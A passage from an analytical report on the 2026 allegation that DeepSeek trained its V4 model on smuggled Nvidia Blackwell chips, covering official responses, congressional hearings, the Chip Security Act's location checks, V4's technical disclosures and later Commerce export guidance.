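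Mao was much more direct on 25 February, when a reporter asked about a US accusation that China had carried out nuclear explosive tests. She called the accusation "unsubstantiated and entirely groundless". The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on February 25, 2026* (2026) contains no question about DeepSeek or chips.

### Nvidia declines to comment

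Nvidia declined to comment, while DeepSeek and the Commerce Department did not respond. When reporters write that a company declined to comment, they mean that it received the question and chose not to answer, whereas readers can't tell whether anyone at a company that "did not respond" considered the question. Reuters first wrote that DeepSeek and Commerce "did not immediately respond", which left open the possibility of a later reply, but dropped "immediately" from the expanded version of the story.

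Nvidia declined to comment, a change from its earlier responses. In June 2025 it contradicted another unnamed US official, in a reply that Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI firm DeepSeek reportedly using shell companies* treated as a denial. In December it called the reported smuggling far-fetched (Alleyne, 2025, *Nvidia Calls DeepSeek Smuggling Claims ‘Far-Fetched’*). In January it defended itself against Moolenaar's letter.

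In December, though, Nvidia was commenting on a specific alleged smuggling scheme, which it called far-fetched. In February, the official said that DeepSeek had used the chips but did not say how it had got them, so Nvidia had no specific method to dispute. Nvidia declined to comment, neither repeating nor withdrawing its earlier statement.

Nvidia did not explain its silence. It may not have known whether the claim was true, because it had no general way to track its chips after delivery and DeepSeek had not yet published the model.

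Nvidia may also not have wanted to contradict the US government, which licenses its exports. That month, the government had granted it a licence to ship a small number of H200s to customers in China, according to Newsquawk's *NVIDIA (NVDA) confirms it was granted a US licence in February*. But Nvidia had contradicted a US official in June, so this can't be the whole explanation unless the new licence had made it more cautious.

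Nvidia may also have stayed silent because it was due to publish its quarterly results two days later, and companies often say little in the days before. Its lawyers could have advised silence for other reasons too. In March prosecutors unsealed the Supermicro indictment, which involved Blackwell servers, but no public evidence links that case to DeepSeek or shows what Nvidia knew about it in February. The public record does not show which of these explanations is right, and more than one could be.

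Nvidia's executives presented the company's results on 25 February and took questions from twelve analysts. Neither the executives nor the analysts mentioned DeepSeek during the call (Nvidia, *Q4 2026 Earnings Call*, 2026), and no analyst asked about smuggling or export controls.

Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, said that the company had not yet earned anything from the H200s that the US had approved, and did not know whether China would let them in. Its $78 billion revenue forecast for the next quarter assumed no sales of data center computing products to China. So Nvidia was not protecting Chinese sales that it expected in the short term.

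Nvidia still wanted to sell chips in China later. Kress argued that the US had to compete for every developer and every commercial business, including those in China, and said that Nvidia would keep talking to both governments. A public argument about DeepSeek's chips would not have helped Nvidia, because backing the official's claim would have strengthened the case against selling chips to China, and a denial could have turned out to be wrong.

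### DeepSeek and the Commerce Department do not respond

DeepSeek was the only party certain to know which chips it had used. Its silence is weak evidence, because it had also not answered reporters about the December report or Moolenaar's letter, and the story came out as China's nine-day New Year holiday was ending. If DeepSeek had a lawful explanation, it had some reason to give it, especially if it hoped to buy H200s. But any answer would have invited more questions about its hardware, from Beijing as well as Washington.

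The Commerce Department's silence mattered more to the status of the allegation, because confirmation from BIS would have turned one unnamed official's claim into the position of the responsible agency. Enforcement agencies often refuse to discuss open cases, so the silence is consistent with an investigation. It is equally consistent with the department not having looked into the matter yet or disagreeing with the official.

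| Who | Reply on 23 and 24 February | Did DeepSeek train on Blackwells? | How did it get them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior US official, unnamed | Made the allegation | Yes | Declined to say |
| Chinese embassy in Washington | Objected to US policy | Neither confirmed nor denied | Not addressed |
| Chinese Foreign Ministry | "Not familiar" with the claim | Neither confirmed nor denied | Did not answer a question about lawful routes |
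| Nvidia | Declined to comment | Neither confirmed nor denied | Not addressed |
| Commerce Department | No response | No answer | No answer |
| DeepSeek | No response | No answer | No answer |

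## February to April 2026: Congress and the Commerce Department

The Commerce Department did not answer Reuters about the February allegation. The next day, 24 February 2026, David Peters, the department's assistant secretary in charge of export enforcement at BIS, testified to a subcommittee of the House Foreign Affairs Committee. The subcommittee's chairman, the Michigan Republican Bill Huizenga, began with DeepSeek.

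### The hearing of 24 February

Huizenga said in *South and Central Asia Subcommittee Chairman Bill Huizenga Delivers Opening Remarks* (House Foreign Affairs Committee, 2026) that Reuters had reported that DeepSeek trained its latest model on "illegally smuggled" Blackwell chips. Reuters had not reported that the chips were smuggled, and the official had declined to say how DeepSeek got them.

Huizenga's inference is reasonable if the chips were in Inner Mongolia, but the official had said only that they were likely there. Huizenga presented his inference as if it were what had been reported. He then used it to argue for his own bill, the Chip Security Act, which he said would ensure that DeepSeek could "never again" get its chips on the black market.

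During questions, Huizenga mentioned the Reuters report and asked Peters about chip smuggling into China. "Yes, there is chip smuggling, it is going on," Peters replied, according to Reuters' *Shipments of Nvidia H200 AI chips to China remain stalled* (2026). He added that it was among his top enforcement priorities. He did not confirm that DeepSeek had any smuggled chips, or any Blackwells.

Peters conceded little by this. The Justice Department had announced a guilty plea in the $160 million Texas case eleven weeks earlier, so everyone in the room already knew that smuggling happened. His silence about DeepSeek is hard to interpret, since an enforcement chief would avoid discussing a company he might be investigating, but he also may not have known. Huizenga said BIS had missed a much larger case in 2024, when Huawei smuggled enough components from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC to make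 the equivalent of 1.5 million AI chips. He said the government found out only because a technology blog told BIS.

### Fines and staff

Peters's written evidence (2026) does not mention DeepSeek, probably because he finished it before the story came out, but it helps explain why BIS might struggle to prove or punish such a case.

The maximum fine for breaking the export control law is twice the value of the transaction or about $374,000, whichever is higher. Peters thought this too low to deter anyone. At the hearing he suggested starting at four times the value, according to IANS's *US warns of AI chip smuggling fueling China’s military push* (2026), though he did not want to discourage companies from reporting their own violations.

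As a rough illustration of why the multiple matters, suppose a dealer makes a 50 percent profit on each shipment and risks only a fine of twice the shipment's value. Smuggling is then profitable on average if the chance of a fine is below one in four. If the fine is four times the value, the chance must be below one in eight. Prison and confiscation add to the deterrent, but a shell company can disappear before it pays anything.

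Peters listed three recent fines:

- $252 million for Applied Materials, which makes chip manufacturing equipment. This was the legal maximum, so the shipments must have been worth about $126 million.
- $95 million for Cadence Design Systems, which makes chip design software.
- $1.5 million for Exyte Management, for failing to prevent transfers within a country.

All three cases involved companies on the Entity List, the US list of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive certain goods. None involved smuggled AI chips, but Peters pointed to criminal cases in Texas and Florida that did. Higher fines would probably do more to make established companies check their customers than to deter people who set up shell companies.

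He also wanted more money for his enforcement office, which received $87 million in fiscal year 2025 and brought in about $278 million: $192 million in penalties, $81 million in forfeitures and $5 million in restitution. IANS reported a funding figure of $191 million from the hearing, which presumably covers all of BIS. The administration had requested a 123 percent increase for enforcement in 2026. Huizenga said the House had supported a 77 percent increase for BIS as a whole, most of it for enforcement, but the Senate had agreed to only 23 percent.

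BIS was especially short of staff abroad. Sydney Kamlager-Dove, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, said it had only 11 export control officers checking how foreign buyers used American goods. Those officers would have had to notice if smugglers dismantled data centers in Southeast Asia after the inspectors left.

### Two letters to Lutnick

On 19 March prosecutors unsealed the Supermicro indictment over servers allegedly diverted to China. Two pairs of lawmakers wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick within days.

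Huizenga and Tom Cotton, a Republican who sponsored the Chip Security Act in the Senate, wrote the first letter, dated 20 March and published by Senator Cotton's office (2026). They listed the DeepSeek allegation among other evidence of diversion and worded it more carefully than Huizenga had in February. They attributed it to "a U.S. official", did not call the chips smuggled, and kept the word "likely" in the claim about the data center.

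The evidence for the items on their list varies a lot in strength. The Texas case had produced a guilty plea. Singapore had charged three people after raiding more than 20 locations. Megaspeed, a Singapore company that had imported over $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, was under investigation. The DeepSeek entry rested on one anonymous official. The list also includes Peters's "yes, there is chip smuggling" as a separate item. His remark did not support the DeepSeek allegation, but a reader could easily think it did because he was answering a question that cited the DeepSeek story.

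Cotton and Huizenga asked Lutnick to start on parts of their bill without waiting for Congress, including a requirement for technical measures against diversion.

Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, went further on 23 March. Their letter, which the Senate Banking Committee (2026) published, does not mention DeepSeek. It made three requests:

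1. Pause and review all active licences for advanced Nvidia chips and servers going to China, or to intermediaries in Southeast Asia. BIS should not renew any until it had checked the users in person and Nvidia had strengthened its compliance program.
2. Require future buyers in Southeast Asia to make binding commitments that outsiders can audit, and revoke the licence automatically after a proven breach.
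3. Determine whether Nvidia's leaders made "materially false or misleading" statements about diversion, and whether these influenced licensing decisions.

The third request concerned Jensen Huang's claim in May 2025 that there was no evidence of chip diversion. The senators argued that public reporting had already contradicted this claim. They cited Singapore's investigation and a rise of over 3,000 percent in Malaysia's chip imports in a single year. The rise in imports is weaker evidence, because a boom in lawful data centers would also increase them.

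The senators asked Commerce to determine whether Nvidia's statements were materially false or misleading. Tom's Hardware's *US Senators call for a halt to Nvidia GPU exports* reported that the senators had said they were. The difference matters legally, because Huang could have been wrong without knowing it. Ignorance is not always a defence, though, because the export regulations count awareness of a "high probability" as knowledge and let officials infer that awareness when someone deliberately avoids the facts. The senators did not show that Nvidia had deliberately avoided them.

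Banks and Warren also argued that if Nvidia could not stop customers in Southeast Asia from diverting chips, it could hardly police the users of H200s that it shipped directly to China. In Southeast Asia, the seller needs to check whether a chip has left the country, while for a licensed H200 in China it needs to check who is using the chip, which is probably harder.

Nvidia told Tom's Hardware that strict compliance was a "top priority" and that it did not service or support diverted systems. Commerce reportedly told Banks and Warren that selling H200s to China under controlled conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem", defending the policy the senators wanted to pause. Its response did not address the Southeast Asian licences or Huang's statements, and it added nothing to what Peters had said about smuggling.

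### Lutnick's statement of 22 April

Lutnick told a Senate Appropriations Committee hearing on his department's budget on 22 April, "We are not selling our best chips to China under any circumstance," according to the Washington Examiner's *Lutnick says US isn’t sending China ‘best chips’ despite Chinese demand* (2026). He made clear that the "best chips" included Blackwells.

This answer was about sales, so it could be true even if smugglers had diverted all of DeepSeek's chips from a lawful buyer in Southeast Asia. The official who made the February allegation had also said that the US was not shipping Blackwells to China.

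Lutnick's exchange with Senator Jeanne Shaheen, a New Hampshire Democrat, was more ambiguous. She said she had intelligence that the US was exporting top-quality chips to China, and he replied, "They have not bought any as of today." If he meant Blackwells from any seller, he was contradicting the February allegation. More likely he meant licensed purchases, because he went on to explain why Chinese cloud companies had not yet bought H200s. The Washington Examiner also reported him as saying that the Chinese government and state-affiliated companies were not buying Blackwells, but DeepSeek is a private company, so that statement does not clearly cover it.

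Trump was due in Beijing on 14 May for trade talks, and a public finding against China's best-known AI company would have complicated them. Lutnick told the committee that a suspended rule, which would have put more Chinese companies under export restrictions, was "part of the balance" of the trade agreement. There is no evidence, however, that the talks were why Commerce made no finding against DeepSeek.

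### Would selling chips help or harm the US?

Chris McGuire, who had criticised the H200 decision in December, and Saif Khan, who led the Institute for Progress study of Hopper chips, took the February allegation as a reason to refuse H200 sales. David Sacks and Huang argued that the sales would slow Huawei.

If the allegation is true, it strengthens the case against H200 sales, because a company that had knowingly used smuggled Blackwells could hardly be trusted to keep the promises that the January rule requires. Smuggling also suggests that Chinese developers cannot get enough good chips at home. If so, each H200 sold to them eases a shortage that the controls are meant to create.

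Sacks argues that, in the longer term, a Chinese developer that can buy from Nvidia has less reason to buy from Huawei, which leaves Huawei with less money and less feedback for improving its chips. Someone who accepts this can also accept the February allegation, and reply that the ban failed to keep Nvidia's chips out of China while denying Nvidia the revenue. Legal H200 sales might also reduce demand for smuggled Blackwells, but they would do so by supplying much of the same computing power, which is what the critics object to.

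Tang and Tran concluded in February that H200 sales would help Chinese companies train leading models in the short term, and that the policy did not appear to be changing China's push towards its own chips. Lutnick's testimony supports the second point. He said that Chinese cloud companies wanted H200s but that Beijing had not let them buy any because it wanted investment to stay with domestic industry.

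This also partly supports Sacks. If Beijing kept the H200 out to protect companies like Huawei, it apparently agreed with him that imports would hurt them. But his policy needs Beijing's cooperation, and the expected harm to Chinese companies that makes Washington want the imports also gives Beijing a reason to block them.

The DeepSeek case provides evidence about whether Chinese companies would respect the conditions on a sale, but almost none about how fast Huawei would improve without Nvidia's competition. By late April, no H200s had been sold, so neither side's prediction about the effects of sales had been tested.

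### How the Chip Security Act would work

Huizenga and Cotton's bill would help the US find out where the chips it sells end up, but would not determine which ones it sells. Huizenga introduced the bill in May 2025, seven months before the first report about DeepSeek and Blackwells.

The details come from the text that Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered in late June for the annual defence bill. Within a year of the law taking effect, Commerce would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced data center chips that go abroad. The text allows several kinds:

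- regular audits or inventories at the buyer's site
- regular statements that all the chips are accounted for, from an American company that keeps control of them or from another organisation that Commerce trusts
- "ping-based" location checks through a trusted server
- other methods that Commerce judges reliable enough

Commerce could choose different methods for different countries and companies. The bill does not direct it to require physical changes to chips, kill switches, or software that stops a chip from working in certain places.

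The location checks work like the Nvidia software that Reuters described in December. A chip in Kuala Lumpur can reply to a trusted server in the same city within a few milliseconds. If the chip were in Inner Mongolia, about 4,300 kilometres away, the round trip would take almost 29 milliseconds even for a signal travelling in a straight line at the speed of light. A smuggler can make a chip seem further away by delaying its reply, but cannot make the signal travel faster. For this reason, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 study by the think tank IAPS, found that such checks would be hard to fake.

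They are also less precise than GPS. Hanoi is under 200 kilometres from the Chinese border, so a check that placed a chip within 300 kilometres of Hanoi would not show which country it was in. The server must also verify which chip is responding. If a smuggler could copy the secret key that identifies a chip, another machine in Malaysia could respond in its place.

A smuggler's simplest response to a check is to disconnect the chip. The chip's failure to reply is then a useful warning only if someone has to report it. The version of the bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March required Commerce to write a rule that "includes" a duty to tell BIS when a check fails. By June, the text said only that the rule "may include" that duty. Commerce could also decide whether to keep a register of where each chip is and who uses it.

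Buyers could also prepare for audits. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, pointed out that the text calls for "periodic" inspections, which need not be random or unannounced. Rehman is a blogger who claims no legal expertise, but the objection is good. If Commerce used only scheduled audits, it could comply with the law and still miss both the dummy servers alleged in the Supermicro case and the dismantled data centers in The Information's report.

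No location check would catch remote access. If DeepSeek rented Blackwells in Malaysia, the chips would be exactly where they were supposed to be.

*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), cautiously favoured the technology. It found that ping-based checks followed up by physical inspections would be the most robust and feasible system, at a "feasible but non-trivial" cost. The report said the checks would produce leads and make smuggling more expensive, but had significant shortcomings that had received too little attention. CSET recommended making a single organisation responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after several resales, and having an independent third party run the servers. Somebody would still have to follow up the leads, and BIS has only 11 officers.

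### The industry's objections and the bill's progress

Chip companies opposed the bill. On 3 March John Neuffer, head of the Semiconductor Industry Association, their main American trade group, objected to "new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms" in *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026). He said rushing such features into law could undermine trust in American chips. In a joint letter, CCIA and other industry groups asked the committee to have experts from industry and NIST, the US standards agency, evaluate the technology before it went ahead.

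The June text partly meets this objection by allowing audits instead of on-chip checks and requiring Commerce to study the options first. Nvidia, a member of Neuffer's group, may also have been less doubtful in private. Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and co-sponsor, said Nvidia representatives had told him in technical discussions that "of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarised MIT Technology Review. Foster had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the claim, but his account is easy to believe because Nvidia had already built software that could do something very similar.

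On 25 March the Justice Department accused two Americans and a Chinese national of plotting to send 600 restricted Nvidia chips worth $170 million to China, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act*. At over $280,000 each, these were more likely servers than single chips. The next day, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*.

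Supporters then tried to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office, reported that a package of amendments to the Senate version would include it and two related bills. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict remote access, and the MATCH Act would restrict exports of chipmaking equipment.

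Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, backed the measures for the first time on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The next day, Faisal (2026) wrote in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Scott's approval was the last the three bills needed to be added to the defence bill. Congressional leaders had not yet released the final text, and Congress still had to pass it.

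If the Chip Security Act becomes law in December 2026 with the June deadlines, Commerce will have until December 2027 to require the checks. The checks would probably apply only to chips that companies export or move after that, so they would not reveal whether DeepSeek already had Blackwells in Inner Mongolia.

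## February to April 2026: what DeepSeek said and disclosed about V4

DeepSeek released V4 on 24 April 2026, two days after Lutnick's testimony. No reply to the February allegation appears in the main documents DeepSeek published about V4 or in English-language coverage from the previous two months. DeepSeek may have replied in a Chinese outlet that foreign reporters missed, but there is no known denial or admission.

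In its launch announcement, *DeepSeek-V4 Preview*, DeepSeek (2026) gave the models' sizes, test results and features without naming any chip. The announcement ended with a reminder, "amid recent attention", to rely only on DeepSeek's official accounts for news, because statements from other channels did not reflect the company's views. This may refer to the chip story, but DeepSeek didn't say what attention it meant, and it had also faced accusations of distillation and months of wrong predictions about V4's release date.

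### Early access for Huawei

Two days after the February allegation, two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that DeepSeek had given Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers a head start of several weeks with V4, but had not shown the model to the US chipmakers Nvidia or AMD (*DeepSeek withholds latest AI model from US chipmakers including Nvidia, sources say*, 2026). Nvidia and AMD declined to comment, DeepSeek and Huawei did not respond, and Reuters could not find out the reason for DeepSeek's decision.

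AI developers usually show chipmakers an important model before its release, so that the chipmakers can get it running quickly on their hardware. A model's weights don't include instructions for any particular chip, so somebody has to write a small program, called a kernel, for each type of calculation in the model. The kernel divides the work among the chip's cores and moves numbers in and out of its memory. V4 has a new attention mechanism, so kernels for older models would not have been enough.

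Good kernels make a model run much faster. *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) tests the larger V4 model on Huawei, Nvidia and AMD hardware and reports a hundredfold performance improvement in 26 days. A chipmaker with early access can do some of the kernel work before its customers start using the model.

Ben Bajarin, who runs the research firm Creative Strategies, told Reuters that the loss to Nvidia and AMD would be minimal. He said most businesses don't run DeepSeek's models and that AI coding tools have cut this kind of work from months to weeks. He thought the decision was probably part of a Chinese government strategy to put American hardware at a disadvantage in China. Neither he nor Reuters offered evidence of an instruction from Beijing. But Jensen Huang said in an April podcast interview that DeepSeek coming out on Huawei first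 would be "a horrible outcome for our nation", according to *DeepSeek Previews AI Model to Run on Huawei Chips*. His warning was also an argument for letting Nvidia sell more chips to China.

### Running a model and training it

Early access is no evidence of which chips trained V4. *DeepSeek Snubs Nvidia for Huawei* explains that chipmakers use it to prepare for inference, or running a finished model. Trained weights can run on any hardware with enough memory and suitable kernels.

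V4 could run on several companies' chips on the day of its release, and DeepSeek obviously had not trained it on all of them. TrendForce's *Huawei Ascend, Cambricon and Hygon Completed Day 0 Adaptation to DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the Chinese chipmakers Huawei, Cambricon, Hygon and Moore Threads had adapted V4 to their chips by then. Developers could also run it on Nvidia's Blackwell chips from the first day, and Nvidia published a guide to doing so.

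Even so, the launch gave the impression that DeepSeek had stopped depending on Nvidia. *DeepSeek unveils AI model for domestic chips* (EHangzhou, 2026), on the Hangzhou city government's website, described a "symbolic break from Nvidia reliance." That is a fair description of the marketing, but it doesn't show how DeepSeek made the model.

At the launch, DeepSeek discussed Huawei's chips in connection with serving customers. It warned that V4 would be limited in how many requests it could handle until Huawei's Ascend 950 systems shipped in large numbers in the second half of the year, according to Chow and Chen in *Huawei, DeepSeek strengthen China’s AI self-reliance with collaboration on V4 model*. It also blamed a shortage of high-end computing power for the price of V4-Pro, which was up to 12 times that of V4-Flash, Digital Pakistan reported. DeepSeek expected to cut the price as Huawei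 made more of the chips, according to Fortune (2026). In May, DeepSeek made a 75 percent discount permanent but did not confirm whether Huawei's supply had improved.

These complaints are not evidence against the February allegation. Several thousand Blackwells would be plenty for a training run, but DeepSeek might still need many more chips to serve its users. If it had smuggled chips, it would also have had good reason not to mention them when explaining its prices.

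### Huawei's claim about training

Hours after the release, Huawei said its chips had been used for part of V4-Flash's training, Baptista reported for Reuters. The Standard reported the same day that DeepSeek had not disclosed which processors it had used.

Huawei's claim is technically plausible. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a paper from July, describes post-training of V4 models on Huawei hardware that adjusted all of their weights. Post-training is the later stage in which a developer teaches a model to follow instructions, reason and use tools. The paper shows that Huawei's chips can do this work, but it doesn't show that DeepSeek used them for it before the release.

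"Part" of the training could mean anything from some fine-tuning to a large share of the main run, so Huawei's claim is compatible with the February allegation.

Reuters reported on 25 February that the US official had also predicted that DeepSeek would publicly claim to have trained V4 on Huawei's chips. DeepSeek's announcement and technical report show no sign of such a claim. The closest statement came from Huawei, and it covered only part of the smaller model's training. DeepSeek could easily have repeated Huawei's statement if it had wanted people to believe that it no longer needed American chips.

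### How big V4 is

DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), gives the fullest account of how the company built the model. Both versions use a design called mixture of experts, which divides much of the model into smaller networks and uses only a few of them for each token (a word or a piece of one). The table therefore lists two sizes for each version, the total number of weights and the number used for each token, and compares them with V3's figures from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024).

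| | V3 | V4-Flash | V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total weights | 671 billion | 284 billion | 1.6 trillion |
| Weights used per token | 37 billion | 13 billion | 49 billion |
| Main training data | 14.8 trillion tokens | 32 trillion tokens | 33 trillion tokens |
| Training chips | Nvidia H800 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Number of chips | 2,048 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| GPU-hours | 2,788,000 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
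| Estimated cost | $5.576 million | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

These sizes allow a rough check on whether DeepSeek would have needed Blackwells. The computation in the main training stage is roughly proportional to the number of weights used per token times the number of tokens. By that measure, V4-Flash took about three quarters as much computation as V3, and V4-Pro about three times as much.

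V3's main training stage took 2,664,000 GPU-hours, or 54 days on 2,048 H800s. At the same efficiency, that cluster would have needed about 41 days for V4-Flash and 160 days for V4-Pro, less than seven months in total. DeepSeek had 16 months between the releases of V3 and V4.

So DeepSeek could have trained V4 on its old H800s. But that would have taken the whole cluster away from experiments and other models for much of that time, and the estimate doesn't include V4's post-training. Blackwells would have been very useful, but V4's size doesn't show that DeepSeek had any.

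### What the V4 report discloses about hardware

The main text of *DeepSeek-V4* mentions Nvidia and Huawei hardware together only once. DeepSeek wrote that it had "validated" a technique on both Nvidia GPUs and Huawei's Ascend AI chips. V4's experts are spread across many chips, which constantly have to send each other data. The technique splits the work into small batches, so that a chip can process one batch while the next is still arriving.

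DeepSeek measured a speedup of 1.5 to 1.73 times for general inference, and up to 1.96 times for some tasks where delays matter most. EHangzhou noted that this was the first time DeepSeek had put both companies' chips in the same validation framework. But DeepSeek could have validated the technique on a handful of chips, and it did not say it had trained V4 on either kind.

The report contains many other signs of Nvidia technology. DeepSeek checked its kernels against versions written in CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, and matched the behaviour of Nvidia's compiler so that the results would be identical. It replaced cuBLAS, Nvidia's matrix multiplication library, with its own software. It also published a CUDA version of the technique it had tested on both companies' chips.

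The most informative passage is about the backward pass, the step in training that works out how to adjust each weight, which isn't used when running a finished model. DeepSeek said it gave each "SM" (streaming multiprocessor, Nvidia's name for a core in its GPUs) a separate area of memory for its partial results, then added them up in a fixed order so that repeating a calculation would give exactly the same answer. DeepSeek also mentioned "our GPU cluster" when describing post-training, and used a different term, NPUs, for Huawei's chips.

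DeepSeek therefore very likely did much of V4's training on Nvidia chips. But Hopper and Blackwell chips both have streaming multiprocessors and run CUDA, so these passages don't show which generation DeepSeek used.

DeepSeek's use of 4-bit numbers is a slightly better clue. During post-training, it rounded the experts' weights to FP4 so that the model would adapt to the loss of precision, then converted them back to FP8 for the calculations, which Hopper chips can also do. But DeepSeek wrote that part of V4's attention mechanism multiplies numbers "entirely in FP4", which Hopper chips can't do directly.

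This is far from proof. The FP4 work was meant to make V4 cheaper to run, so DeepSeek may have been designing for chips its users would have. Developers can also imitate FP4 arithmetic on older hardware, and newer chips from companies other than Nvidia support it too. DeepSeek had been following Blackwell's number formats since at least December 2024, when it noted in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* that the new chips would support low-precision arithmetic with finer scaling. The main text of the V4 report does not mention Blackwell.

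### What DeepSeek left out

DeepSeek was much more open about V3. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* gave the number of H800 GPU-hours in its opening summary and described the hardware in a section called "Compute Clusters". Each server held eight H800s linked by Nvidia's NVLink, and InfiniBand connected the servers. The report also broke down the total by stage, listing 119,000 GPU-hours for teaching the model to handle longer texts and 5,000 for post-training, in addition to the main run.

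The V4 report does not give the type or number of chips used for training, the GPU-hours or the cost, although it describes the training software, the data, how fast DeepSeek adjusted the weights, and when training became unstable. It says that unspecified details follow V3, but that sentence is in a passage about the model's architecture, so it does not mean that DeepSeek used H800s again.

DeepSeek's formal documentation doesn't identify the chips used to train V4. In a model card published in English and Chinese, DeepSeek (2026) listed "required hardware", but this refers to the equipment users need to run V4. DeepSeek also promises in the card that it strictly follows the law when it collects training data, but it gives no similar assurance about its chips.

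The omission looks deliberate. DeepSeek knew how much interest there was in its hardware, and it had described V3's hardware in detail. It also published almost everything else about V4's training, although V4 was still a preview in April and DeepSeek might have planned to disclose more later.

### Was this what the official had predicted?

The official had told Reuters that DeepSeek would remove technical indicators of American chips. The V4 report still contains many references to Nvidia's software, so the omission fits better with an attempt to hide which Nvidia chips DeepSeek had used than with an attempt to hide that it had used American chips at all.

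DeepSeek may have had other reasons for not naming its training chips. Many AI companies keep their training hardware secret from competitors. Naming any Nvidia chip would have spoiled a launch that Chinese media were celebrating as a success for Huawei. And after the House committee's letter about Nvidia's help with V3, DeepSeek may have decided that disclosing its hardware only gave its critics more to use against it.

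Still, if DeepSeek had trained V4 on H800s, the easiest way to answer the allegation would have been to say so, as it had for V3. Naming smuggled Blackwells would have invited an investigation. The omission therefore makes the allegation somewhat more likely, but it isn't close to proof, because DeepSeek also had strong political reasons to stay silent.

The report also cannot show whether DeepSeek removed anything from the model itself. Outsiders could only look for traces left in the published weights, as Unemployment Labs did in November.

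## May to October 2026: Commerce guidance, wider accusations and China's replies

On Sunday 31 May 2026, five weeks after DeepSeek released V4, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published one page of guidance about selling Nvidia's best chips to Chinese companies outside China. *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) concerns purchases through a subsidiary abroad, which is one way DeepSeek could have obtained Blackwells. BIS did not name DeepSeek or any other company in it.

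### The gap in the licence rules

US officials feared that a Chinese company such as Alibaba could have a subsidiary in Singapore or Malaysia buy Blackwell servers without a licence, as Stanciuc reported. BIS's own history of the rules shows how sellers might have come to think this was allowed:

1. On 17 November 2023, BIS began to require a licence for advanced chips going to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent was in China, wherever the company itself was. The requirement also covered Macau and other countries under US arms embargoes.
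2. In January 2025, under President Biden, the AI Diffusion Rule created a worldwide licence requirement for the most powerful chips. It moved the 2023 requirement for those chips into the same section of the regulations.
3. In May 2025, under President Trump, BIS announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule's new requirements.

A seller could conclude that the 2023 requirement had lapsed along with the worldwide one, and that a Chinese group's Singaporean subsidiary therefore counted as an ordinary Singaporean buyer.

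The January 2026 rule on the H200 did not settle whether sales to buyers with Chinese parent companies needed a licence. It kept the presumption of denial for those buyers, but the presumption applies only when BIS reviews an application, and a seller who thought it needed no licence would not have applied.

In the guidance, the Bureau of Industry and Security answered that the 2023 requirement had applied all along. On 17 June, its *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) added that the guidance also covers products containing the chips. Data centers mostly buy whole servers, so a rule covering only bare chips would have achieved little.

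The guidance came just after a ruling by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026), the office found that BIS had not completed the notifications to Congress that its non-enforcement policy required. The firm thought the mistake left the older licence requirement intact.

Stanciuc described the purchases as legal, but on BIS's reading they needed a licence, and a seller without one broke the rules. A company facing a fine could argue that BIS had left the question unclear for a year. BIS admitted in the guidance that people had been asking about it.

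DeepSeek probably did much of V4's training during that year. If it had bought Blackwells through a subsidiary and kept them in Malaysia, lawyers could have argued about whether anyone had broken the law. But there is no public evidence that it did, and the gap never applied to China itself. If the chips were in Inner Mongolia, as the official thought likely, whoever sent them there needed a licence regardless of what BIS had meant in May 2025.

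### Chips that companies already had

The most disputed passage in the guidance is about chips that buyers had already received. BIS wrote that, "until further notice", the guidance does not require "bona fide operators of data centers" who otherwise follow the export rules to stop using, storing, disposing of or servicing those chips.

Operators had reason to want this assurance because knowingly using or servicing an unlawfully exported chip can break US rules. Without it, a data center with a Chinese parent might have had to switch its chips off once BIS declared that the old requirement still applied. The law firm Baker McKenzie reads the passage as a limited exception to the ban on using or servicing such chips. Hogan Lovells, another law firm, takes it to cover data centers that may have received chips without a valid licence.

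BIS did not define "bona fide", and Baker McKenzie thought the phrase could cover several kinds of business involved in running a data center. The firm advised operators to recheck their obligations when they take on customers, add capacity or change their services. It also told them to follow BIS's May 2025 policy statement on using advanced chips to train AI models, among other documents.

A Malaysian data center that had bought Blackwells in good faith could therefore probably keep running them, and a Chinese developer might continue training models there. The passage seems much less likely to protect someone running smuggled chips in Inner Mongolia. That operator would be violating the export rules in other ways, and the chips would be unlawful regardless of the guidance.

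### Warren, Kim and the July hearing

Democratic senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim attacked the administration the next day (Alper, 2026, *Sens. Warren and Kim blast Trump for allowing AI chips*). Warren said that by not updating the rules, the government "may have inadvertently" let Chinese companies get the best American AI chips. She wanted Lutnick to testify to the Senate Banking Committee about what she called his "reckless mismanagement" of BIS. The Commerce Department did not immediately respond.

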